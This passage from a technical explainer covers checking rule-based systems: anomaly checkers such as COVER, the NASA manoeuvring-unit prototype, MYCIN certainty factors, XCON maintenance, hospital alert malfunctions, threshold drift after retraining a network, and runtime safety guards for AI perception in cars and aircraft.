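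A gap is harder to notice. Suppose there is no sign and no van, and the car approaches a traffic light during a power cut. Rule 2 covers only a red light, so no rule fires and the car continues at 50 km/h. The engine also returns an empty result on an open road, so the glue logic can't distinguish a missing rule from a situation that needs no action. A fifth rule for dark traffic lights would close this gap, but the rule base would still not cover flashing lights or police officers directing traffic.

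### Four kinds of anomaly

Since the early 1980s, researchers have written programs that search rule bases for such problems. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, sort these problems into four types of anomaly.

| Type | Meaning | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes no conclusion, whatever the input | Adding "if a stop sign is less than 30 metres ahead and the road is icy, the car must stop" |
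| Ambivalence | Some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot hold together | Rules 3 and 4 with a stop sign ahead and a van behind |
| Circularity | A conclusion depends on itself | "If the car must stop, it is in a stopping zone" and "if the car is in a stopping zone, it must stop" |
| Deficiency | Some possible input leads to no conclusion | The dark traffic light |

A checking program can recognise "brake hard" and "do not brake hard" as a contradiction from their form alone. But it can detect a conflict between "brake" and "accelerate" only if someone has declared that a car should never do both at once.

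An anomaly is a sign of a probable error, which may lie elsewhere. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, point out that a rule may look redundant because another, more general rule has lost one of its conditions. The mistake may also be in the redundant rule itself. In the icy-road example, the author may have meant the rule to apply from 60 metres and forgotten to change the number. Deleting the redundant rule would remove the only trace of the mistake.

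### Checking pairs and checking chains

The checks that take the least computation examine one rule at a time. They find conditions that no input or rule can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses, and inputs that no rule reads. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rules.

The next level compares every rule with every other rule, which takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 rules. A computer can do this easily, but a pair check would miss the contradiction in the car's rules. Preece and Shinghal define two rules as an ambivalent pair if their conclusions clash and the conditions of one include the conditions of the other. Rules 3 and 4 share no conditions, so they are not an ambivalent pair. They clash only when the car must stop, is moving fast and has a vehicle close behind, and "the car must stop" is a conclusion of rule 1 or rule 2.

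To find that case, a program has to follow whole chains of rules back to the inputs. If each rule has b conditions and chains are d rules long, there are about b^d paths to trace. With three conditions per rule, there are 27 paths for chains of three rules but about 3.5 billion for chains of 20. The number of input combinations can also grow exponentially. Each input may have to be true, have to be false or not matter, so n inputs give 3^n combinations, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs.

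Real rule bases have stayed far below these limits, mainly because their chains are short. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that KB-Reducer, a checker from AT&T Bell Laboratories, took 10 hours to check 570 rules in full and generated 35,000 input combinations. A current laptop would probably do the same work in minutes or less. But faster machines help little in the worst case, because each extra input can triple the work.

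### What COVER found in five real systems

Preece and Shinghal ran their checker, COVER, on five expert systems that had already passed other checks. The developers had tested all five, typically on many real and invented cases, and delivered them to users. Three were in daily operation and two were demonstrations. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* later gave counts for four of them, leaving out a system for neurological diagnosis. Size here means the number of rules and similar objects.

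| System | Purpose | Size | Some of what COVER found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Detecting faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit (NASA) | 170 | 10 redundancies |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes (3M) | 230 | 5 redundancies, 4 conflicts, 16 gaps |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care (UK health service) | 405 | 4 circular chains, 17 gaps |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing telephone equipment faults (Bell Canada) | 1,060 | 7 redundancies, 10 conflicts |

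Many of the anomalies that COVER flagged were real errors, and the developers corrected them. One was in DISPLAN, which plans care for patients. One rule concluded that a homeless patient will not be going home. Another concluded that all questions about a homeless patient's home are irrelevant, and the list of such questions included "going home". For a homeless patient, DISPLAN could therefore answer the same question with both "no" and "irrelevant". Each rule is reasonable on its own, and the contradiction is visible only to someone who checks the list.

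DISPLAN's rules also contained a loop. To decide whether an occupational therapist supports a patient's mobility, the system checked whether the patient needed extra support. That depended on whether any service, including the therapist, already supported the patient's mobility.

Preece and Shinghal found three kinds of anomaly that often turned out to be harmless:

- A general rule sometimes covered the same cases as a more specific one, but the engine always tried the specific rule first, as the authors intended.
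- Some loops deliberately described circular reasoning, and the engine could detect and leave them.
- Many gaps were situations in which the system was supposed to do nothing.

The first kind is harmless only while the rules stay in the same order. In DMS1, one rule listed four warning lamps and the circuit cards to replace. A later rule listed three of the same lamps and fewer cards. The system gave the right advice because its engine tried rules in file order. Preece and Shinghal considered adding "and the fourth lamp is off" to the second rule, which would have made the order irrelevant, but the developers kept the shorter rules.

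COVER also proposed a rule for a case that could not occur, in which a technician finds a fuse intact and then replaces it. The designer knew that the question about replacing the fuse comes up only after someone finds it blown, but the program did not have that information.

The checks that took the least effort were the most useful, because they found many anomalies and a large share were errors. In the NASA system, for example, one rule required the automatic attitude hold to be off and the gyroscope to be on. The two cannot occur together, so the rule could never fire; its author had typed "off" instead of "on".

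The five systems show that delivered rule bases contain errors, but not what share of those errors a checker finds, because nobody knows the total. To measure that share, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted errors in a 207-rule system that monitors satellite batteries. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, they made three faulty versions with about 25 planted errors each, then tried a checker for contradictions and redundancy, a checker for gaps, and a tool that generates test cases.

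Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reports that the contradiction checker found at least 35% of the planted errors in every version, each of the other two tools at least 27%, and all three together at least 61%. Fewer than 29% of the detected errors were found by more than one tool, so it helps to use several. However, in the worst version the three together may still have missed almost four in ten errors.

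Consistency checkers miss some errors. If an author types 4 metres instead of 40 in a rule about following distance, the rule may still fire, its conclusion is still useful, and it may contradict nothing. Preece writes that such programs "have no access to semantic knowledge about the real world". The limit of 40 degrees per second that blanked the displays on Flight 903 would probably have passed all of these checks, because the rule was consistent even though it was based on a false belief about how aircraft move. Testing against real cases can expose such a belief, but only if the cases include one where it is false.

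### A 104-rule prototype at NASA

NASA's manned manoeuvring unit was a backpack with 24 small thrusters that let an astronaut fly free of the spacecraft. It had two independent sides, A and B, each with its own electronics, and either side could control the unit if the other failed. Astronauts had to detect and isolate faults by hand. A demonstration program was meant to do this automatically, using 104 rules in CLIPS, a rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center.

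The program compared the pilot's commands with the signals the electronics had sent to the thrusters. Seventy-three of the rules listed the correct thrusters for each command. If the thrusters did not match, the program marked a side as suspect, tested both sides in backup mode and recommended which one to use.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined this program by reading it, analysing it with tools and running it. They list eleven problems. Several are typing errors, such as two rules with the same name, or a rule that records the fact "checking thruster" where the others use "checking thrusters". A rule language that accepts any text as a fact gives no error for this, and the misspelled fact never matches. The list also includes the four rules about the attitude hold that contain "off" instead of "on".

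Three of the problems are more serious. If the pilot gives no command, the program loops forever. If the pilot gives two commands at once, it skips every test and reports that all is well. If someone changes the order of the rules in the file, the program can declare a faulty side good.

The second problem is that the program concludes a side is good when no test rule fires, and each test rule fires only when it finds a mismatch for one particular command. All 73 rules about thrusters assume a single command, so when the pilot rotates and moves at the same time, none of their conditions hold and the program finds no mismatch. In the run that Rushby and Crow logged, the pilot had commanded a rotation and a downward movement. Side A had turned on only one downward thruster, although moving down takes two on each side. Five rules fired, and the program printed that both sides were on.

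That was a gap in the rules, but the published COVER results list no gaps for this program. One probable reason is that COVER looks for inputs that lead to no conclusion, whereas here the program reached a wrong conclusion because no test rule had fired. The inputs in the logged run were partly nonsensical, but combined commands were routine on the real unit, whose electronics could handle a rotation and a movement together.

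The third problem is in the "choose" step of the cycle. Rushby and Crow gave the program a fault that affected side A in both normal and backup mode, and tried the same rules in two orders.

| Order in the file | What the program did with faulty side A |
|---|---|
| Rules that test come first | Suspected it, tested it, found it bad |
| Rules that decide on recovery come first | Suspected it, never tested it, declared it good |

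Marking side A as suspect makes two rules match at once. One tests the side in backup mode, and the other declares it good if there is no failure on record. The program works only if the test fires first, so that any failure is recorded before the other rule checks for one. CLIPS lets programmers assign priorities to rules, and the program used eight levels of them, but these two rules had the same priority. According to the manual, the firing order was not guaranteed for rules of equal priority that match on the same fact. The version of CLIPS in use happened to fire the rule that came earlier in the file first, and the programmers had apparently come to rely on that. A different version could have broken the program even if its rules stayed the same.

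Rushby and Crow call the belief that rules are declarative, meaning that a reader can understand them without knowing how a machine executes them, "a dangerous, but widespread, delusion". They tried to prove that the program followed the right procedure, but failed because their proof method deliberately ignored how the engine picks a rule. COVER also treats rules as timeless statements, so it can't detect errors that depend on which rule the engine picks. Rushby and Crow rewrote the program, originally 1,500 lines, in about 100 lines of BASIC, an old and simple programming language.

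This is one small prototype, and its task suited rules badly. The program had to test one side, then the other, then choose between them, and ordinary code expresses a fixed sequence like that directly. Rushby and Crow acknowledge that firing order matters much less where rules suit the problem, as they may in diagnosis. Preece also cautions that the study provides little evidence about how well the checking methods work, since nobody controlled which errors were in the program. Still, the rule layer around a neural network is closer to NASA's task than to diagnosis, because it has to check first, then accept or reject, and only then draw conclusions. Engineers therefore have good reason to write that sequence as ordinary code and use an inference engine only to reason about accepted facts.

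As an easy test, Rushby and Crow also propose letting the engine choose at random among rules of equal priority. If the answers change from run to run, the program depends on an order that nobody specified. Later versions of CLIPS have a setting for this random choice.

### Certainty factors and counting evidence twice

COVER can only check rule bases whose facts have no degree of certainty. In MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, specialists gave each rule a certainty factor from −1 (the conclusion was certainly false) to 1 (it was certainly true). If the rule's condition was uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the condition's certainty. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 and a condition with a certainty of 0.9 supported its conclusion with a certainty of 0.72.

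When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

x + y × (1 − x).

Two rules that support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.7 give a combined factor of 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.94. The first rule falls 0.2 short of certainty, and the second closes 70% of that gap. This is reasonable if the rules rest on separate evidence, such as a pressure gauge and a strain sensor on the tank wall.

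Now suppose both rules rely on one network's reading of the gauge. The first rule concludes from a reading above 8 bar that the pressure is dangerous, with a factor of 0.8. The second draws the same conclusion from the fact "gauge in the red zone", with a factor of 0.7. The glue logic creates that fact whenever the same reading is above 8 bar. The formula again gives 0.94, but the total should stay at 0.8 because the second rule adds no evidence. If the network misreads the dial, both rules are wrong. Five such rules with a factor of 0.7 each would raise the total to 0.998.

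In 1986 David Heckerman, then also at Stanford, showed that the original definition of certainty factors in terms of probability did not agree with the formula for combining them. He then looked for definitions that did agree, and all of them depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

In one probabilistic definition of certainty factors, a positive factor x stands for a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − x). A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 5, and 0.7 to a ratio of about 3.3. Multiplying them gives 16.7, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/16.7 = 0.94. MYCIN's formula for combining positive factors is therefore the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false.

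If the pressure is dangerous 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19), a ratio of 5 raises the probability to 21%, and a ratio of 16.7 raises it to 47%. So a certainty factor of 0.94 does not mean a probability of 94%, though a user could easily read it that way.

Heckerman also showed that the method works for chains of rules only if they form a tree, in which no piece of evidence reaches a conclusion by two routes. The gauge reading above reaches its conclusion by two routes. Heckerman thought these assumptions rarely held in practice.

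MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. In a blind comparison from 1979, outside specialists rated its treatment plans for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's experts. Its advice also changed little when researchers made the certainty factors much coarser, which suggests that the medical content of the rules mattered more than the factors' exact values. These results are somewhat reassuring for short chains of rules written by one careful team, but less so when several rules, written at different times, all use the output of one network.

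During the 1980s Judea Pearl and others developed an alternative, the Bayesian network, which Heckerman adopted in his later medical work. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. For the gauge, an arrow runs from the true pressure to the network's reading, and another from the reading to "gauge in the red zone". Once the reading is known, the red zone adds no information about the true pressure, so the calculation gives 21% no matter how many rules mention the red zone.

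A Bayesian network requires someone to supply more numbers. A node with ten yes-or-no influences can need a table of 1,024 probabilities, and exact calculation can become intractable for large networks with many loops. The network prevents double counting only where its designers have included the shared source. If they treat two cameras as independent when both look through the same dirty window, the network double counts their evidence, as MYCIN's formula would.

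Checking programs can help a little here too. Preece describes how EVA, a tool from Lockheed, could detect rules that would give both "risk is high" with 80% certainty and "risk is low" with 90%, but it would not have flagged the value 0.94.

### Outside the cases the authors imagined

A rule base can work well on the cases its authors had in mind and fail abruptly on cases just beyond them, often with no sign of an error. This is called brittleness. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades building a store of common-sense knowledge to overcome it, gave the example of a medical program that diagnoses a rusty old car with measles. The program makes this mistake because it has rules about spots but none about whether the patient is a person.

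Uber's software in Tempe was brittle because its designers had given pedestrians a goal only at crosswalks. NASA's prototype was brittle because its authors had assumed one command at a time. Neither assumption appeared in the rules as a condition the program could test, and each was only implicit in the cases the rules left out.

Rushby and Crow recommend that a program check its basic assumptions explicitly, or at least not appear to work normally when they fail. Their BASIC version does this by printing an error message if it receives two commands, no command, or a command that does not fit the current mode. A single rule could have done the same in the prototype by reporting that no test is possible unless exactly one command is active.

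An engineer can also add a default rule that calls an operator whenever no other rule has fired. That would handle the dark traffic light. But on an open road, the engineer would have to add a rule for "nothing to do", or the default would call the operator constantly. The default also misses every case in which a rule fires when it should not, like the one for measles.

Engineers can also check a rule base's conclusions in the same way as a network's output. Preece recommends Rushby's distinction between what a system must never do and how good its answers should be. Engineers may be unable to define the best way to load a lorry, for example, but they can state exactly when a load is dangerously unbalanced. A separate balance check then works on every plan a loading program produces, including plans for cargo that the rule writers did not anticipate. Because it tests only balance, it will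 also accept a plan that leaves half the goods behind.

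## What change over time does to a rule layer

A rule base can be free of gaps and contradictions when it goes into service and still give wrong answers a year later. Conditions may change. If a plant replaces its 10-bar gauge with a 16-bar one, for example, a range check written for the old gauge will reject correct readings of 12 bar. Someone may edit one rule and break another. Someone may also retrain the network, so that a threshold chosen for the old scores no longer suits the new ones. The best records of the first two problems come from programs without neural networks: a computer maker's expert system from the 1980s and the alert rules that hospitals use today.

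### XCON and its 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers with hundreds of optional parts, so most orders were unique. Before building a system, staff had to find any parts missing from the order and work out where each part would go. After Digital's own attempts to automate this failed, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program, later known as XCON, which Digital began using regularly in January 1980.

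After seven years, XCON had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year, which is about 12 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to modify.

Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, gives some of the reasons. Over the years, programmers had used tricks to force rules to fire in a particular order, so anyone who added a rule had trouble making it fire at the right point. Some rules served more than one situation, and a programmer changing one could not be sure what its author had intended. The NASA prototype also depended on firing order, but a person could read all 104 of its rules.

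Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began to write XCON's successor in it. In RIME, a programmer assigns each rule to a "problem space", which covers one subtask, such as choosing a power supply. A problem space can have a method, for example to propose options, eliminate the unsuitable ones, apply one and then review the goal. RIME supplies rules that keep these steps in order, so programmers need fewer tricks. It also has templates that limit rules to permitted forms.

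Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's potential to make maintenance easier. Digital was still writing XCON's successor, so there was no maintenance history to compare with XCON's. The researchers could judge whether the design ought to help, but not how much time it saved.

In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) found that some AT&T telephone products changed almost as fast as XCON, on a schedule that the programmers did not control. Their program kept the product knowledge separate from the rest of the code, in a language whose compiler flagged many inconsistencies. They say this made maintenance easier but give no measurements.

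### Getting experts to say what they know

Rules also change because the first version leaves so much out. McDermott started with two manuals and an engineer's description of the subtasks, and wrote about 250 rules that could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that the program had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so special cases had taken twice as many as the basic task (McDermott, 1981, *The Formative Years*).

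McDermott got those extra 500 rules by running real orders through the program and showing the experts the results. When an expert found a mistake, the two of them discussed when the program's action would be wrong and what it should do instead. One conversation usually led to several rules, because the mistake reminded the expert of related cases. Digital then tested the program on 50 recent orders, and six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

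Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that the knowledge in expert systems often comes without a statement of its limits. An engineer who says that the tank's pressure cannot rise faster than 1 bar per second may be thinking of the present pump but is unlikely to mention it. If the plant later installs a stronger pump, nothing in the rule base will show that the limit depended on the old one.

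### Hospital alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Hospitals run some of the best-documented rule layers in daily use. An electronic health record shows an alert when a patient's data meet a rule's conditions, such as "if a patient has taken this drug for a year without a blood test, suggest one". Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures of such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. To estimate how many alerts were missing or extra, they fitted a trend to each alert's daily count in normal periods, allowing for growth and weekends, and compared it with the count during the failure.

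| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | 9,774 alerts missing, or 29% | Over 3 years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade included a tidying of the code | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
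| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | An outside service that classifies drugs failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

Users reported the extra alerts almost immediately, including a mammogram suggestion for a healthy two-month-old boy after the upgrade. No one reported the missing alerts. Wright discovered the amiodarone failure by chance, when the alert did not appear during a demonstration to other researchers. The failure had started slowly because patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert. Only patients who started the drug after the change had the new code, and the rule did not apply to them until they had taken it for a year.

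The team then plotted the counts of all 201 active alerts and noticed a gap in the lead alert. The two conditions added to its rule tested the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match, so they were always false. Someone had already removed them by then, but the hospital's change log recorded neither the addition nor the removal, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained. The number of missing alerts overstates how many patients missed a test, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

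The heart alert failed because its rule treated a missing fact as false. The classification service listed no drugs in the aspirin group, so the rule marked every heart patient as untreated.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed hospital information officers through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from user reports, and only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every failure before it reached users. Officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all officers could be lower.

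Later work suggests that the Boston hospital was not a special case. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that involved the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. A rule with such a list might treat a skin cream like a tablet.

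In Oregon, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined five years of counts for 226 alerts in a widely used commercial system (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). Of 21 suspicious patterns, they confirmed four as malfunctions, explained eight as legitimate changes and could not classify nine. Neither the analysts nor the users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert went silent because the hospital had closed the department it applied to. Another, which reminded staff to give flu vaccine before discharge, stayed off for two of five seasons because someone had to switch it on every autumn. At this rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one confirmed malfunction a year, or more if some of the unexplained patterns were also faults.

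### Alerts that people override

An alert can also fire as intended and have no effect because the clinician dismisses it. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, using data from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%.

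One of the eleven alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. The technical team found no error in the rule and no recent edit. The rise came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert also went to bedside nurses, who thought monitoring isolation was not their job. The team recommended showing it only to infection control staff, but did not report whether that reduced the overrides.

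Dismissing an alert is often the right decision. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), reviewers rated the content of most alerts as correct, but many alerts were not relevant to the patient. Narrower rules may do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a painkiller alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, so how well a rule works can depend on the department.

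How forcefully a system presents an alert also seems to matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. Each level covered different kinds of mistake, so the level itself may explain only part of the gap. Still, an engineer who downgrades a noisy rule to a reminder after complaints may in effect be switching it off.

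*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. This habit also makes malfunctions harder to find, because hospitals rely mainly on users to report them. Someone who dismisses every alert unread won't notice when one starts to fire for the wrong patients.

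Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for each override and using machine learning to suppress unwanted alerts. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), each has proved feasible only in single-site studies. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) mentions a medical centre whose staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut alerts by 75%.

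### When the network changes and the threshold does not

Retraining a network can have the same effect as changing the amiodarone code, because the glue logic still interprets the output the old way. Suppose the gauge reader is choosing between 6 and 7 bar, with negligible scores for every other class. A difference of 2.94 between the two scores gives a softmax confidence of 95%, the threshold the engineer chose for accepting an answer.

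Someone then retrains the network for longer, and every score doubles. The network still picks the same class for every picture, so its accuracy does not change. But a score difference of 1.47, which gave 81% confidence, is now 2.94 and passes the threshold. To accept the same pictures as before, the engineer would have to raise the threshold to 99.7%.

In the invented figures for the gauge reader, a 95% threshold accepted 4 wrong readings per 1,000 pictures and an 80% threshold accepted 12. After the retraining, the 95% threshold behaves much as the 80% threshold did before, so almost three times as many wrong readings reach the rules. If retraining had halved the scores instead, the program would have withheld many more correct readings and called the operator far more often.

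Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a hand-set threshold may be invalid once the model updates on new data, and that resetting many thresholds by hand is slow and error-prone. They recommended having a program choose each threshold from labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For rare errors, this takes a lot of examples.

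Improving the network can make the whole system worse. For example, an engineer may have added 0.3 bar in the glue logic because the old network read 0.3 bar too low. If the new network reads correctly and the correction remains, the program reports 0.3 bar too much. Adding a class can also shift the class numbers. If engineers add "bus" and the training software numbers classes alphabetically, the number that meant "pedestrian" may now mean "other".

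Sculley and colleagues suggest that each prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used. Glue logic could then reject output from model versions it hasn't been tested with. They also warn about "undeclared consumers", programs that read a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Retraining the gauge reader doesn't change the other small networks, but it changes the input to every rule that uses the gauge, including rules another team wrote.

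The paper describes problems its writers had run into but does not measure how often they occur. These problems could affect most of the code in a mature system, which the paper says may be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code.

### Keeping a rule layer up to date

A basic precaution is to keep a set of regression cases, which are inputs with known correct results, and run them all after every change. The Boston hospital had no such test for rules that nobody meant to edit. One stored case of a two-year-old without a lead test would have exposed the two accidental conditions. Wright and colleagues recommend running the tests in the live system, since a copy may not depend on the same outside services. They also recommend that someone other than the rule's author test it.

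Regression tests can go out of date as well. A test using a stored patient record with the old amiodarone code would have kept passing for all three years. Tests that use the old network's stored outputs can't show whether a threshold still suits a retrained network. After retraining, engineers have to run the new network on stored pictures and compare the whole program's results with the earlier ones, including how many readings it withholds.

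Software can also list the rules that a change puts at risk. *Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) proposed such a tool for rules based on law, which can change overnight. If someone removes a value from the list of possible values, the tool finds every rule that uses it. Adding a value can also make a rule wrong. For example, a rule that expresses "not green" as "red or amber" becomes wrong when someone adds "flashing". A tool like this would have flagged the amiodarone rule on the day the code changed, if the people who changed the code had used it.

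Counting how often each rule fires doesn't require knowing what changed, and it is the method with the best evidence. Plotting the counts exposed the lead alert in Boston and the four malfunctions in Oregon. Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, which raise an alarm when a count is too far from its average. For simple counts, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average. A rule that fires 80 times a month has a standard deviation of about 9, so its normal range is 53 to 107 if the limit is three standard deviations. One Oregon alert dropped from a similar level to fewer than 10 a month, far below this range.

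The charts worked on 154 of the 226 rules, because the others had no stable history. They flagged 18 of the 19 patterns in those rules that an expert had found suspicious, plus 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert. That is a precision of 29% measured against the expert's judgment, not against confirmed faults. The team confirmed at most four of the 62 flagged rules as malfunctions, but it did not investigate the 44 that had looked normal. The number of alarms is still modest, at about one a month over five years.

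Control charts work badly for rules that rarely fire, which include many safety rules. A rule that fires twice a month on average will not fire at all in about one month out of seven by chance, and the chart's lower limit falls below zero, so a month with no firings raises no alarm. Another of the chart's tests raises an alarm after eight counts in a row on the same side of the average, but that takes eight months. For the pump rule, it is quicker to feed the program a stored picture of a dial at 9 bar every day and check that it advises stopping the pump, without sending that advice to the operator.

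A change in the counts doesn't show whether the rule, the network or the world has changed. Sculley and colleagues also suggest comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often that label actually occurs. If the gauge reader reports 7 bar twice as often as last month while manual readings stay the same, the network or the camera is the more likely cause. They recommend a limit on how many actions a system may take before a person investigates, set high enough that normal use doesn't reach it.

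Someone also has to decide when to retire a rule. At the Mayo Clinic, whoever proposes a new alert has to report on its value within three months of its launch, but Al Wahsh and colleagues found that alerts also need a permanent owner after that. A review date for each rule would prompt the owner to check whether its assumptions still hold, such as which pump is installed. None of these studies measured whether review dates prevent malfunctions, and a date helps only if someone acts on it. Oregon's flu alert had a fixed date every autumn, and staff missed it twice.

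## Checkers that depend on sensors or on another network

A rule layer can be complete, consistent and up to date and still approve a dangerous action, because its rules test facts from a sensor or another network, and those facts may be wrong. The tank's limit of 1 bar per second may be correct, but the checker applies it to the pressure that the camera's network reports. If that reading is stuck at 6.0 bar, the checker evaluates the action as if the tank were at 6.0 bar, whatever the actual pressure.

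### Guards that need no AI, and guards that do

Bloomfield and Rushby divide what a machine needs to know into two parts. The local model describes the current state of the machine's surroundings, such as the pressure in a tank or the positions of nearby cars. The domain model describes how those surroundings behave, such as how fast pressure can rise or how long a car takes to stop. Engineers can usually write a domain model by hand and check it carefully, but the local model has to come from sensors, and some sensors are much easier to interpret than others.

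In an assuredly guarded system, the checker uses no AI for perception or action. For example, ordinary navigation and guidance equipment can keep an AI-flown aircraft inside a block of airspace. Many robots could work inside a similar "virtual cage". In an unassuredly guarded system, the checker depends on AI, usually for perception. A self-driving car is the standard example because its checker needs AI to locate pedestrians.

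Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 23 metres to stop, so the checker orders it to brake if a pedestrian ahead is closer than that. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away but the network estimates 30, the checker lets the car drive on, although it can no longer stop in time. If the network misses the pedestrian, the checker has no distance to test. A proof that the code calculates the 23 metres correctly would not prevent either failure because, as Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

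Engineers could protect the tank with a pump rule that uses the network's reading of the dial in the camera image, or with a pressure switch that cuts the pump's power at 9 bar. The rule depends on the network reading the dial correctly, but the switch works even if the network misreads it.

### Relying less on learned perception

The closest equivalent to the pressure switch in a car is an automatic emergency brake that uses radar or a laser scanner (lidar) and conventional software to detect something solid ahead. It protects against only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also mention American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

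Simple guards also cause needless stops. One reason, according to Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, is that a laser signal alone can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly is enough. The car's main system then also has to avoid setting off the brake, so it may have to reject a safe manoeuvre.

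Another option is to narrow the job until a simple guard is enough. A shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the driving conditions into narrow types, each with its own guard. In traffic, the guard could be radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could be cameras with conventional software that look further ahead and reduce the speed. Another component must then recognise which conditions apply, and a mistake would select the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this recognition may be simple enough to do reliably, but they don't test the idea.

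Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a check of this kind for a small network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The check requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and within limits for four other angles. Navigation sensors supply all six numbers, so the check needs no AI and engineers can verify it. Only 64% of a public set of 12,212 training pictures met these limits, and the researchers trained the network on those alone.

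This position check confirms that the aircraft is where the network was designed to work, but not that the picture is usable. The researchers made test pictures with fog, blur and noise without changing the position data, so the check accepts a foggy picture whenever it accepts the clear one.

A third option is a second perception system with different sensors, software or training data. Multiplying the two systems' error rates gives the chance that both fail, but only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call that calculation simplistic, because some scenes are hard for any system. They doubt, for example, that any test set included a pedestrian thrown under the car, as happened in the Cruise accident. Testing can support modest confidence that two systems fail independently, but not nearly enough to justify multiplying very small error rates.

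Two perception systems will also sometimes disagree. Uber's test car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and its software ranked them by priority. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software kept changing its classification of the victim partly because it prioritized one sensor system and then another. If the two systems instead interpret their surroundings separately, the main system may see a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it while the emergency brake detects an unknown obstruction and stops the car hard.

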